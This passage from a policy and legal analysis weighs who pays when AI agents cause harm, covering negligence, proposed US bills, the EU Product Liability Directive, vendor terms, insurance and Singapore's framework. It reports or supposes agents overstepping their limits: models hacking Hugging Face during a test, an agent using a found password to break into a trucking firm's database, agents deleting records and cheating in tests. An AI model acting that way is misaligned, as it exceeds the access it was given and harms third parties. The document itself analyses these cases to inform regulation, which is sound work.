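In most of these cases, the developer took far longer to discover the incident than to give notice of it afterwards. A duty to report that begins at discovery does not shorten the first delay, and it may even discourage companies from checking their logs closely. A further weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act is that it would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test, so the duty would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although the bill's sponsors named it as an example when they introduced the bill on 23 July. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

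A better rule would also require developers to check, within a week or so of each run, the logs of any agent that could have reached the internet. The volume of records is no longer a good reason not to check them. After its first search missed the January break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. But Anthropic was looking for break-ins, and it published the results on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the false tip.

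## Liability rules: one accident under four laws

OpenAI trained, ran and instructed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was only one obvious defendant. More often, one company will run an agent on another company's model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) discusses who should pay when such an agent harms a third company, and the answer depends heavily on which law applies.

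Suppose a freight broker builds an agent on an AI laboratory's model and uses it to collect delivery times from trucking companies' websites. One small trucking company, which has never dealt with the broker, keeps its delivery times behind a login page. The agent finds an old password in a public file, logs in, and corrupts the company's booking database while trying to export a table. The trucking company pays $60,000 to restore its systems and loses $140,000 of business in the meantime. Nobody at the broker or the laboratory told the agent to log in or knew that it had.

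| | US negligence law | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | The broker, the developer or both | Both, under different standards | The developer | Both, because the broker built the agent |
| What the victim must prove | Carelessness that caused the loss | For the developer, poor safeguards and a hacking ability it should have known about; for the broker, something closer to recklessness | That the developer's agent caused the harm | A defect that caused the damage |
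| Losses that count | Injury and property damage, but rarely purely financial loss | Probably clean-up costs and lost revenue, as under the CFAA now | Depends on how the final text defines harm | Individuals' injuries, and damage to their private property and data |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | A proposal, announced on 1 October | A discussion draft, published on 7 October | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December |

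### Negligence

The trucking company would probably start with a negligence claim. No American statute protects software companies from such claims, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out. The trucking company would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that a careful business would have acted differently, that doing so would have prevented the damage, and that the law compensates for this kind of loss.

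The trucking company would have an easier case against the broker, which let its agent log in anywhere with any password it found. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites would have cost very little. To show that the developer was careless too, the trucking company would need to know how the developer had trained and tested the model. A court can order the developer to hand over its training and testing records, but a small company may run out of money for lawyers before it gets them.

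The claim would be simpler if a human clerk had used the password. An employer generally has to pay for a tort that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. Software has no legal duties to break, so it can't commit one. LawAI sees this as a reason to give agents duties of their own. The broker would still pay, since the agent has no money.

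Even if the trucking company proves carelessness, it will probably recover nothing if the court treats the whole $200,000 as purely financial loss. Hugging Face would face the same obstacle. If the court instead accepts that corrupting a database damages property, the company can normally claim for the repairs and for the business it lost as a result.

Product liability law is not much more helpful. American courts have traditionally classified software as a service or as information, according to Berbari and Laws, and an influential summary of the law defines a product as "tangible personal property". That is starting to change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* calls the classification of AI as a product a turning point, and a federal judge let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead in a case about a teenager's suicide. But product liability law, too,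 mainly covers injury and property damage.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two senators want to change the hacking law to deal with accidents like this one. On 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He argued that an agent is a product like any other, and that whoever makes one recklessly should be responsible if it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

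The bill would amend the CFAA, which at present requires intent. The most detailed summary is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It lists three main provisions:

- **Operators**, meaning those who run agents, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack.
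- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could bring cases against either.

The broker would probably escape liability because it didn't know what its agent would do. The developer would find it hard to deny knowing that its model could hack, since the leading laboratories test for this and publish the results. The developer would have to argue that its safeguards were reasonable, and a court would consider much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

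Hawley himself described a standard that is harder to prove against developers. According to Roll Call, he announced the day before the hearing that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design, and recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. The choice of standard is especially important for the criminal provisions. Murphy says executives could go to prison, but American criminal law rarely imprisons people for ordinary carelessness.

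The bill could help the trucking company mainly because the CFAA defines loss broadly. The definition covers both repairs and revenue lost while service is interrupted, so all $200,000 could count. But unless the bill also lifts the CFAA's bar on claims for negligently designed software, a victim could make little use of the developer standard and would depend on an attorney general to take up the case. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at the hearing that Congress give consumers an express right to sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks.

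Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Its prospects look poor either way. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again. Other AI bills had made little progress by September, according to Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, and most Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

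### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act a week after the hearing. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

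Under a rule like this, the trucking company would not need the developer's test records. It would still have to show that an agent running on that developer's model had caused the damage, which could be difficult because its own logs might show only a valid password and a cloud provider's IP address. It would need the broker's records to connect the login to the agent, and the agent to the model.

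The developer would also have to pay for an accident that the broker could easily have prevented. It could try to recover the money from the broker afterwards, if their contract or state law allowed it.

Members of Congress publish discussion drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill, so the details may well change. The definition of harm matters most to the trucking company. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it does not by itself make financial loss recoverable. If the final text covers only injury and property damage, the company will again have to argue that its database is property.

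### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. A new version of the law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether software is one.

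If the accident happened in the EU, both companies could be liable. The developer made the model, which is a component of the agent. The broker counts as a manufacturer because it built the agent, even if for its own use. If the model was defective, each company could owe the full amount. If the broker had instead subscribed to a finished agent, it would not be a manufacturer, and the claim would be against the agent's vendor and the model's developer.

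Under the Directive, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful the manufacturer was. To make proof easier, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. In most countries, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would have trouble using this defence for an agent that uses passwords it finds.

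But the trucking company would get nothing, because only individuals can claim. Even a self-employed driver could not claim for equipment used exclusively for work, or for corrupted data used even partly for work. Nor could the driver claim for purely financial loss on its own. Axios writes that the Directive will make it easier for people to seek compensation, which is accurate for individuals but not for companies.

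Suppose one of the company's drivers had his phone synced with the booking system, and the agent's mistake also wiped his family photos. He could claim the cost of recovering them, even if it was only €300, because the new version of the Directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. The broker and the developer might therefore owe him that amount but owe the company nothing under the Directive for its $200,000 loss.

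The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped businesses too. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that a company's breach of its legal duties had caused the harm, and could have ordered the company to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and confirmed the withdrawal that October, according to the website AI Standard of Care.

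A European trucking company would therefore depend on national law, which varies. French law generally lets the victim of a careless act claim compensation for purely financial loss. The main German rule protects listed interests such as health and property, so a German court would also have to decide whether corrupting the database had damaged property.

### How each rule changes what companies do

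Liability rules also affect how much care companies take beforehand and whether they run a risky task at all, as some invented figures for the broker illustrate.

Suppose each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200,000 of harm to a stranger. The expected harm, or average over many tasks, is $20 a task. The broker can halve the risk by spending $5 a task to have a person approve logins to unfamiliar sites.

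American judges sometimes decide what counts as carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Here the approvals cost $5 and prevent

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $200,000 = $10

of expected harm, so negligence law demands them.

After paying for the approvals, the broker earns $8 per task, and strangers still face $10 of expected harm. If the $8 is the task's whole benefit, each task makes society $2 worse off. Under negligence, the broker has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $10 per task, loses $2 and stops.

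Negligence cases are nearly always about how a company did something, although a court could in principle decide that a careful company would not have run the task at all.

These results assume that the broker can pay. If it has only $100,000 in assets, it will go bankrupt after an accident and the victim will get half of the damages. Under strict liability its expected cost is then $5 instead of $10, which leaves it $3 ahead, so it runs the task again.

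The approvals are now in doubt as well. They cost the broker $5 and reduce its expected payments from $10 to $5, so it gains nothing from them. If it had slightly fewer assets, it would save money by dropping them. A negligence rule gives the same broker a stronger reason to be careful, because spending $5 frees it from liability altogether.

| The broker's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
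|---|---|---|
| Below $50,000 | Runs the task without approvals | Runs the task without approvals |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | Runs it with approvals | Runs it without approvals |
| $100,000 to $160,000 | Runs it with approvals | Runs it with approvals |
| Above $160,000 | Runs it with approvals | Stops |

Strict liability works better than negligence against a company with plenty of money, but it can work worse against one with little. This is a reason to apply it to large developers and to be more careful about applying it to small deployers, unless the law also requires those deployers to carry insurance.

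The figures also depend on every victim finding out whose agent did the damage. If only half do, even a rich broker's expected cost falls to $5, and the broker goes ahead. Poor records therefore weaken strict liability just as a lack of assets does. They also weaken negligence, because a company that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to pay for precautions.

Companies do not know the chance of an accident to within a factor of ten, and neither do courts. Under negligence, the court has to estimate that chance to decide whether a precaution was worth buying, whereas strict liability leaves the estimate to the company, which pays if it is wrong. Strict liability therefore has an advantage when the company knows far more about its agent than any judge does.

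### Should reasonable care be a defence?

Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, is concerned with the harm that remains after a company has taken every sensible precaution, which is the $10 in the broker's case. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, he writes that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies have to ask whether negligence is an adequate framework. Reasonable care seems unable to eliminate that risk, since no developer can yet guarantee that its model will never overstep.

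Driving is an imperfect counterexample, even though negligence law deals with most accidents that careful drivers cause. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, and nearly all American states require them to carry insurance. The trucking company posed no comparable risk to the broker and got no benefit from the broker's agent.

Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for a rogue agent, argued for strict liability in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In his view, negligence cases focus on specific precautions that the victim can identify, such as a missing approval step, and rarely examine larger decisions, such as whether to release a system that nobody fully understands. He proposed that courts treat the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already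 carries strict liability.

The standard example of such an activity is blasting with dynamite. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* mentions another reason for strict liability that fits AI well: victims may lack the evidence to prove a specific careless act. The comparison with dynamite is convincing for an agent with strong hacking skills and unrestricted internet access, but much less so for one that sorts invoices. A rule for all AI agents would cover both.

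The White House prefers existing law, which courts can apply now, without waiting for Congress to define an agent. Ohm told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. But he does not think this is enough, and LaCasse reports that he wants strict liability where an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. That would not help the trucking company, whose losses are financial.

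The administration has also suggested limiting existing law. Its policy framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The recommendation might not affect the trucking company, since the broker was not trying to break the law, but it would affect victims of deliberate attacks. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the Senate hearing about a model that had guided attackers into a water facility's control network, where they tried more than 2,800 logins. The attackers committed a crime under existing law, but a utility is unlikely to collect money from them, and the developer may be the only defendant it can find.

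The day before the hearing, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". An injured stranger cannot sue a company for breaking a moral commitment, although the breach might count as evidence of carelessness.

#### Innovation

Critics worry that broad liability will stop useful work. The newsletter fathomai warns that even a duty of reasonable care could hamper innovation without making society much safer, partly because judges and juries decide what was reasonable case by case, so a company can't know in advance what they will decide. Official standards would reduce this uncertainty. Sabin describes a House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have NIST write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but a court could use them as evidence of what a careful deployer does.

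Strict liability avoids disputes over what was reasonable but costs the company more. It led the broker to drop a task that earned $8. If customers value the task enough, the broker can raise its price by a little over $2 and continue. But if part of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, such as competitors who copy a new method, the broker can't charge for that part, and strict liability may stop work that is worth doing. This is the best version of the innovation argument, but it supports a public subsidy at least as well as it supports leaving the cost with the stranger the agent harms.

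At the hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst framed the worry as one about competition with China. The law of the place where the harm occurred can govern a tort claim, so a Chinese company whose agent damaged an American business could face the same rule as an American company. But collecting damages from the Chinese company would be far harder, so strict liability might in practice burden American developers more.

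#### Looking for danger

Another objection is that liability can punish companies for studying their own products. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits will discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to do so. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or independent experts to oversee AI systems in advance.

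The concern applies most directly to negligence and to the Hawley-Murphy bill, because both depend on what a developer knew or should have known. A developer that tests its model's hacking skills creates evidence against itself. The "should have known" standard reduces the advantage of staying ignorant but does not remove it. Under the CLAIM Act, liability would not depend on what a developer knew, so a developer would have more reason to look for problems and fix them. It might still hesitate to publish its findings, since a public report could help a victim prove that the model caused the harm.

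Other approaches trade some liability for better information or quicker payment. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more, and with no-fault schemes that compensate victims quickly. Immunity would reward the kind of investigation that Ramakrishnan wants, but complete immunity would cost the trucking company its claim because an auditor had approved the agent. The trucking company would do better with a no-fault fund, which might pay it within weeks even if nobody could identify the agent. But if every developer pays into the fund at the same rate, none saves money by being more careful.

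### Developer or deployer?

Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In this accident, that is the broker, which could have limited its agent to approved sites or blocked unfamiliar logins. The developer did not know which websites the agent would visit or what it would be looking for.

But a single improvement by the developer can benefit every deployer. If the developer trains the model not to use passwords it happens to find, thousands of brokers are safer, including those that would never have thought of the problem. The developer also has the staff to test for such behaviour, which a small broker doesn't.

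The evidence on agents that overstep supports putting some liability on both model developers and deployers. In the *SNARE* tests, the scaffold mattered more than the model, which suggests that whoever builds the agent has more influence than whoever develops the model. But in Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates differed enormously between models, and deployers can only choose among the models that developers make.

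Joint and several liability would let the trucking company collect the whole $200,000 from either the broker or the developer, and leave those two to divide the cost between themselves. This protects the trucking company if the broker is bankrupt. It also gives the developer a reason to supervise its customers, for example by refusing to serve those that run agents without limits. But the developer would probably raise its prices to cover accidents caused by careless deployers, so careful deployers would pay part of that cost.

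A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, takes this approach and bases each company's share on its contribution to the harm. It treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and cancels contract terms that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. Otherwise, the developer could use its standard terms to pass the cost back to the broker.

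Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill from 2025, would focus on the developer. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. Dismissal is reasonable for a company that bought a finished agent and followed the instructions. Here, dismissal would be a poor result if the court did not count the broker's careless setup as misuse, because the broker could have prevented the accident most easily and would drop out of the case.

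Pearson (2026) would go further and shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them to understand. The argument is strong for Dana, who cannot inspect her travel assistant and controls little beyond her request and the accounts she connects. But the broker does not need to understand the model to know that its agent can reach any website, so the argument is weak in its case.

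#### Open models

Liability is hardest to divide when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The developer can't see how people use the model, withdraw it from a careless customer or stop someone from removing its safeguards. If the CLAIM Act made such a developer strictly liable for everything its model did, publishing weights could become too risky for any company with money to lose.

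The Future of Life Institute's bill would release a developer only if somebody had "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. Removing the safeguards from an open model is a substantial change but a widely foreseen one, so the developer would probably remain liable. The Hawley-Murphy standard of reasonable safeguards could also leave the developer liable, since a court might decide that a safeguard is not reasonable if a user can remove it in an afternoon.

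葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say help defenders and increase transparency. Hugging Face's experience supports them, because it needed an open model to analyse the attack when commercial ones refused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open models are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

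The EU Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for the software's defects. This seems sensible, because the company chose the model, runs it and can add limits the model lacks. But many companies that choose free models are small, and the only company liable for a victim's $200,000 loss may be unable to pay.

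## Vendor contracts and insurance: who finally pays

The trucking company could sue two businesses it had never dealt with. A firm that buys an agent, by contrast, has accepted the vendor's terms, which largely determine what it can recover when the agent fails. The firm must bear any loss the vendor does not cover, or insure against it.

### What the vendors' terms say

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf. Users must set limits, review the agents' actions and take responsibility for any purchases. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user is supposed to contact the bank or payment provider, but that would not have helped Dana much with her $640 ticket.

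Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, also make the user responsible for all of an agent's actions and warn that these actions may not "operate as you intended". Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, requires customers who let agents run code without review to accept all the risk, including data loss, and to keep their own backups. These terms are in its *Master Services Agreement*, which is undated but recent enough to mention Cursor's new name, Grok Build.

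OpenAI requires users to review an agent's actions, but only with oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Even that is awkward, since people buy agents to avoid approving each step. A user can probably comply while letting an agent sort holiday photos unwatched, but probably not while letting it manage a live database that way.

Hosting companies also face the question of who is responsible when AI acts in a customer's account, as Railway did with PocketOS. Vercel has revised its terms to clarify this, including for cases where the AI acts through another company's tool that the customer has connected.

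The vendors also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual ChatGPT plans, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its business customers, and Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover individual Cursor plans. The dates for the Anthropic and Anysphere terms come from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

| Product and type of plan | Date of terms | Most the vendor will pay | On a $200-a-month plan |
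|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual | 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' payments, or $100 if greater | $2,400 |
| Claude, individual | 8 October 2025 | Six months' payments, or $100 if greater | $1,200 |
| Claude, business | 17 June 2025 | Twelve months' fees | $2,400 |
| Cursor, individual | 13 January 2026 | Six months' payments, or $100 if greater | $1,200 |
| Cursor, business | Undated | Twelve months' fees | $2,400 |

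### A $300,000 loss

Suppose a small firm pays $200 a month for an agent, and the agent deletes its customer records, costing the firm $300,000 of business. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, the firm can recover at most $2,400, or 0.8% of the loss. If it subscribed only three months ago, it can recover at most $600.

The firm may well recover nothing, because all five sets of terms separately exclude lost profits. The cap would then apply only to other costs. If the firm paid a specialist $5,000 to restore the records, it might get $2,400 back. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude even direct losses like this one, and Anysphere's business terms exclude liability for recovering lost data.

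The firm's own customers may also sue it, say for $100,000. A vendor's indemnity, a promise to cover other people's claims against the firm, would not help because the business terms limit it to intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the agent copied somebody's code. The individual plans don't include an indemnity.

The customer's promises to the vendor are often broader. A firm on OpenAI's individual terms must reimburse OpenAI for any claim related to the firm's use of the service, including lawyers' fees. Anthropic's consumer terms require this of every user. If the same people sued the vendor for $100,000, the firm would have to cover that too. The liability caps protect only the vendor, so the firm could lose $400,000 in total and receive nothing.

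Anthropic's business terms are narrower, requiring the customer to cover claims about the data it supplied or about use that broke Anthropic's rules. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, also required the customer to cover claims related to any application it had built. Under a clause like that, the freight broker would have to repay the developer if the trucking company sued the developer over the broker's agent.

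Caps like these are normal for software, and there is a reasonable case for them. The small firm pays $2,400 a year, so if more than one in 125 such customers lost $300,000 each year, full compensation would cost the vendor more than it earned from the plan. The broad indemnities are harder to defend, because the vendor knows far more than a small firm about how its model fails.

### When a cap does not apply

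Anysphere's business terms lift the liability cap for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct. But they separately exclude lost data, revenue and profits, with no exception for either. A customer could therefore prove gross negligence and still be unable to recover most of its loss under the contract.

Courts and statutes sometimes override these terms. California law governs most American customers' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or for harm it causes wilfully. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. California courts also generally won't enforce a release from liability for gross negligence. But they normally enforce a cap between two businesses when the vendor was merely careless, which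 is the most likely situation after an agent's mistake.

European law is stricter, mainly for consumers. EU rules on unfair terms can free a consumer from a one-sided clause. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person under the new Product Liability Directive. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act protects businesses too, by requiring many liability caps in standard terms to be reasonable. ConductAtlas suggests the Act may limit Anthropic's cap, but Anthropic's contracts with British business customers specify Irish law, so the Act might not apply.

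A liability cap binds only the parties who agreed to it. The trucking company never accepted anyone's terms, so neither the broker nor the developer could use a cap to reduce its $200,000 claim, though the company would still have to win that claim under the ordinary rules of liability. If it won against the broker, and the broker paid the developer $3,000 a month, the broker could probably pass on no more than $36,000 (a year's fees), leaving it to pay at least $164,000 itself.

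### Which ordinary policy would respond?

Most businesses already have insurance that might cover an agent's mistake, but they bought it with other risks in mind.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Difficulty with an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's claims for injury, property damage or harms such as defamation | Standard American policies don't count data as property |
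| Cyber | The firm's own costs, and other people's claims, after a security failure | There may have been no intruder |
| Professional indemnity, also called errors and omissions | Clients' claims over mistakes in the firm's work | It doesn't cover the firm's own lost business |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | Some insurers now exclude any claim involving AI |

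Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the PocketOS incident to show why cyber insurance may not cover a loss caused by AI. Nobody broke in, so the event that triggers the policy may never have happened. The more an AI system does by itself, the less likely such a policy is to pay. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and a firm with that cover would have a much better claim.

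Which insurance policy applies can depend as much on how the injured person describes the harm as on what the agent did. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by Fenwick, a law firm that advises technology companies, explains that a claim about defective software may fall under errors and omissions cover, while a claim about leaked data may fall under cyber cover. If each insurer has narrowed its own policy, an accident can end up covered by neither.

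Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes from a general liability policy all injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. Another, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only the category that includes defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition covers any trained system able to create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model almost certainly qualifies, since even its commands are text.

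These clauses make little difference to a firm like PocketOS, because general liability insurance would rarely have paid for its deleted data anyway. They matter more to a company whose agent writes something false about a competitor or runs machinery that injures a visitor.

Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover AI-related attacks. But Infosecurity Magazine warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. QBE and Beazley have introduced lower limits of this kind for certain AI risks. Assured (2026), an insurance broker, defends them because they confirm coverage that was previously unclear. For the small firm, $500,000 would be plenty, and it matters more whether its policy covers a mistake by its own agent at all.

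If the policy does pay the full $300,000, the insurer normally takes over the firm's claim against the vendor. The same cap applies to that claim, so the insurer can recover at most $2,400 from the vendor. It passes the remaining $297,600 on to all its customers through their premiums.

### Policies written for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1. Auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the results affect the price of cover (Fortune, 2025). The insurance could pay if, for example, an AI sales agent exposed customers' personal details.

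In February 2026, AIUC insured the agents of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that established insurers back the policy, which covers data leaks and financial loss from an agent's false statements. Whether it was the first AI insurance policy is debatable, since Armilla was already selling cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

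According to Insure Your Agent, an anonymous buyers' guide, Armilla now offers up to $25 million of cover per incident, and HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched an AI policy for small American businesses in March 2026. Prices are hard to find, but Agent Insured, another anonymous guide, puts $5 million of cover at roughly $15,000 to $45,000 a year, depending partly on how much the agent can do by itself. That is six to nineteen times what the small firm pays for the agent, though the firm would need much less cover.

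No insurer seems to have publicised a payout under one of these policies. Insurers seldom publicise claims, so some may have paid, but buyers can't yet see how an insurer interprets the wording after a real loss.

### Insurers as private regulators

AIUC hopes insurance will make agents safer as well as pay for their failures. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand precautions, and it sees claims from many companies rather than just one. It could refuse to cover a firm that leaves production credentials where a coding agent can read them. A small firm that ignores NIST's voluntary guidance might follow the same advice to get a lower premium.

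*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC report whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, cites successful precedents. One is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers helped set up in the 1890s to test electrical equipment for fire risk. Another is the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn how patients had been harmed.

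But liability insurers have a financial reason to prevent only the losses they would have to pay for. If the trucking company can't legally recover its financial loss, the broker's insurer gains nothing by preventing the accident. Insurance will therefore probably protect the companies that use agents better than it protects strangers.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest, since it promotes the standard and sells the insurance. TBPN Digest compares the standard to Moody's credit ratings, but Moody's had a similar conflict. Sellers of mortgage securities paid Moody's to rate them, and it gave top ratings to many that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The insurers behind AIUC's policies would lose money if its audits were lax, so the quality of the audits may depend on how closely those insurers check them.

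#### Too little data

Suppose an insurer covers 300 firms for a year and has no claims. The true risk could still be about 1% per firm, because even at that risk there is about a 5% chance of a year without claims (0.99^300). If each claim cost the full $5 million, the expected cost would be $50,000 per firm, more than the highest premium Agent Insured quotes. More years of data would normally narrow the range of plausible risks, but vendors replace their models every few months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to the risk of this year's agent.

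Some useful data already exists, but insurers have recorded it under other headings. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports an AIUC estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in conventional policies. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses. If insurers pooled these claims, they could learn a good deal before the specialist policies produced many claims.

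#### Many losses at once

Correlated losses are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $300,000 in a given year. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $30 million. If the accidents are independent, it will almost never face more than 130 claims, which would cost $39 million, so it can plan for a bad year.

Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that harms them all. The average cost is still $30 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $3 billion in a year with a faulty update. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

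The risk is somewhere between these extremes. PocketOS's data loss was close to an independent accident, caused partly by one token in one file. But the EchoLeak flaw was in a product that many companies used, and the theft of Drift's tokens exposed hundreds of customers at once. Customers can limit the damage from such failures, but only the vendor can fix the cause, so an insurer that regulates customers has limited influence over its largest risk.

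Some insurers protect themselves by excluding events in which one AI failure affects many customers. This would leave the small firm uninsured if the faulty update deleted its records. AIUC's report instead suggests a fund that the leading developers own jointly, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, or government support. The report describes a hypothetical severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. AIUC would benefit if more companies bought cover.

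After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk. A similar scheme for AI would make large losses easier to insure, but it would weaken the case for relying on insurers as regulators, because they would have less reason to prevent losses that the government would pay for.

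## Singapore's framework: limits set before an agent acts

Singapore's government has published guidance on what a company should decide before it switches an agent on, whereas courts and insurers mostly deal with an agent's mistakes afterwards. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital industry, published the guidance as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's digital ministry, MDDI, says in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the framework was launched on 22 January and is the first of its kind. Raji and Bashir also found no other formal framework devoted to agents.

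The current text is version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### What deployers should do

IMDA's advice is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. The first of its four parts is about limiting the damage an agent could do. IMDA says deployers should apply least privilege, have the agent follow a written procedure where one exists, and be able to take it offline. It prefers limits enforced by software to limits written in a prompt, for the reason shown by the PocketOS case. It also says users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule is sensible but not sufficient,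 since Copilot was vulnerable to EchoLeak even though it had only the employee's own access.

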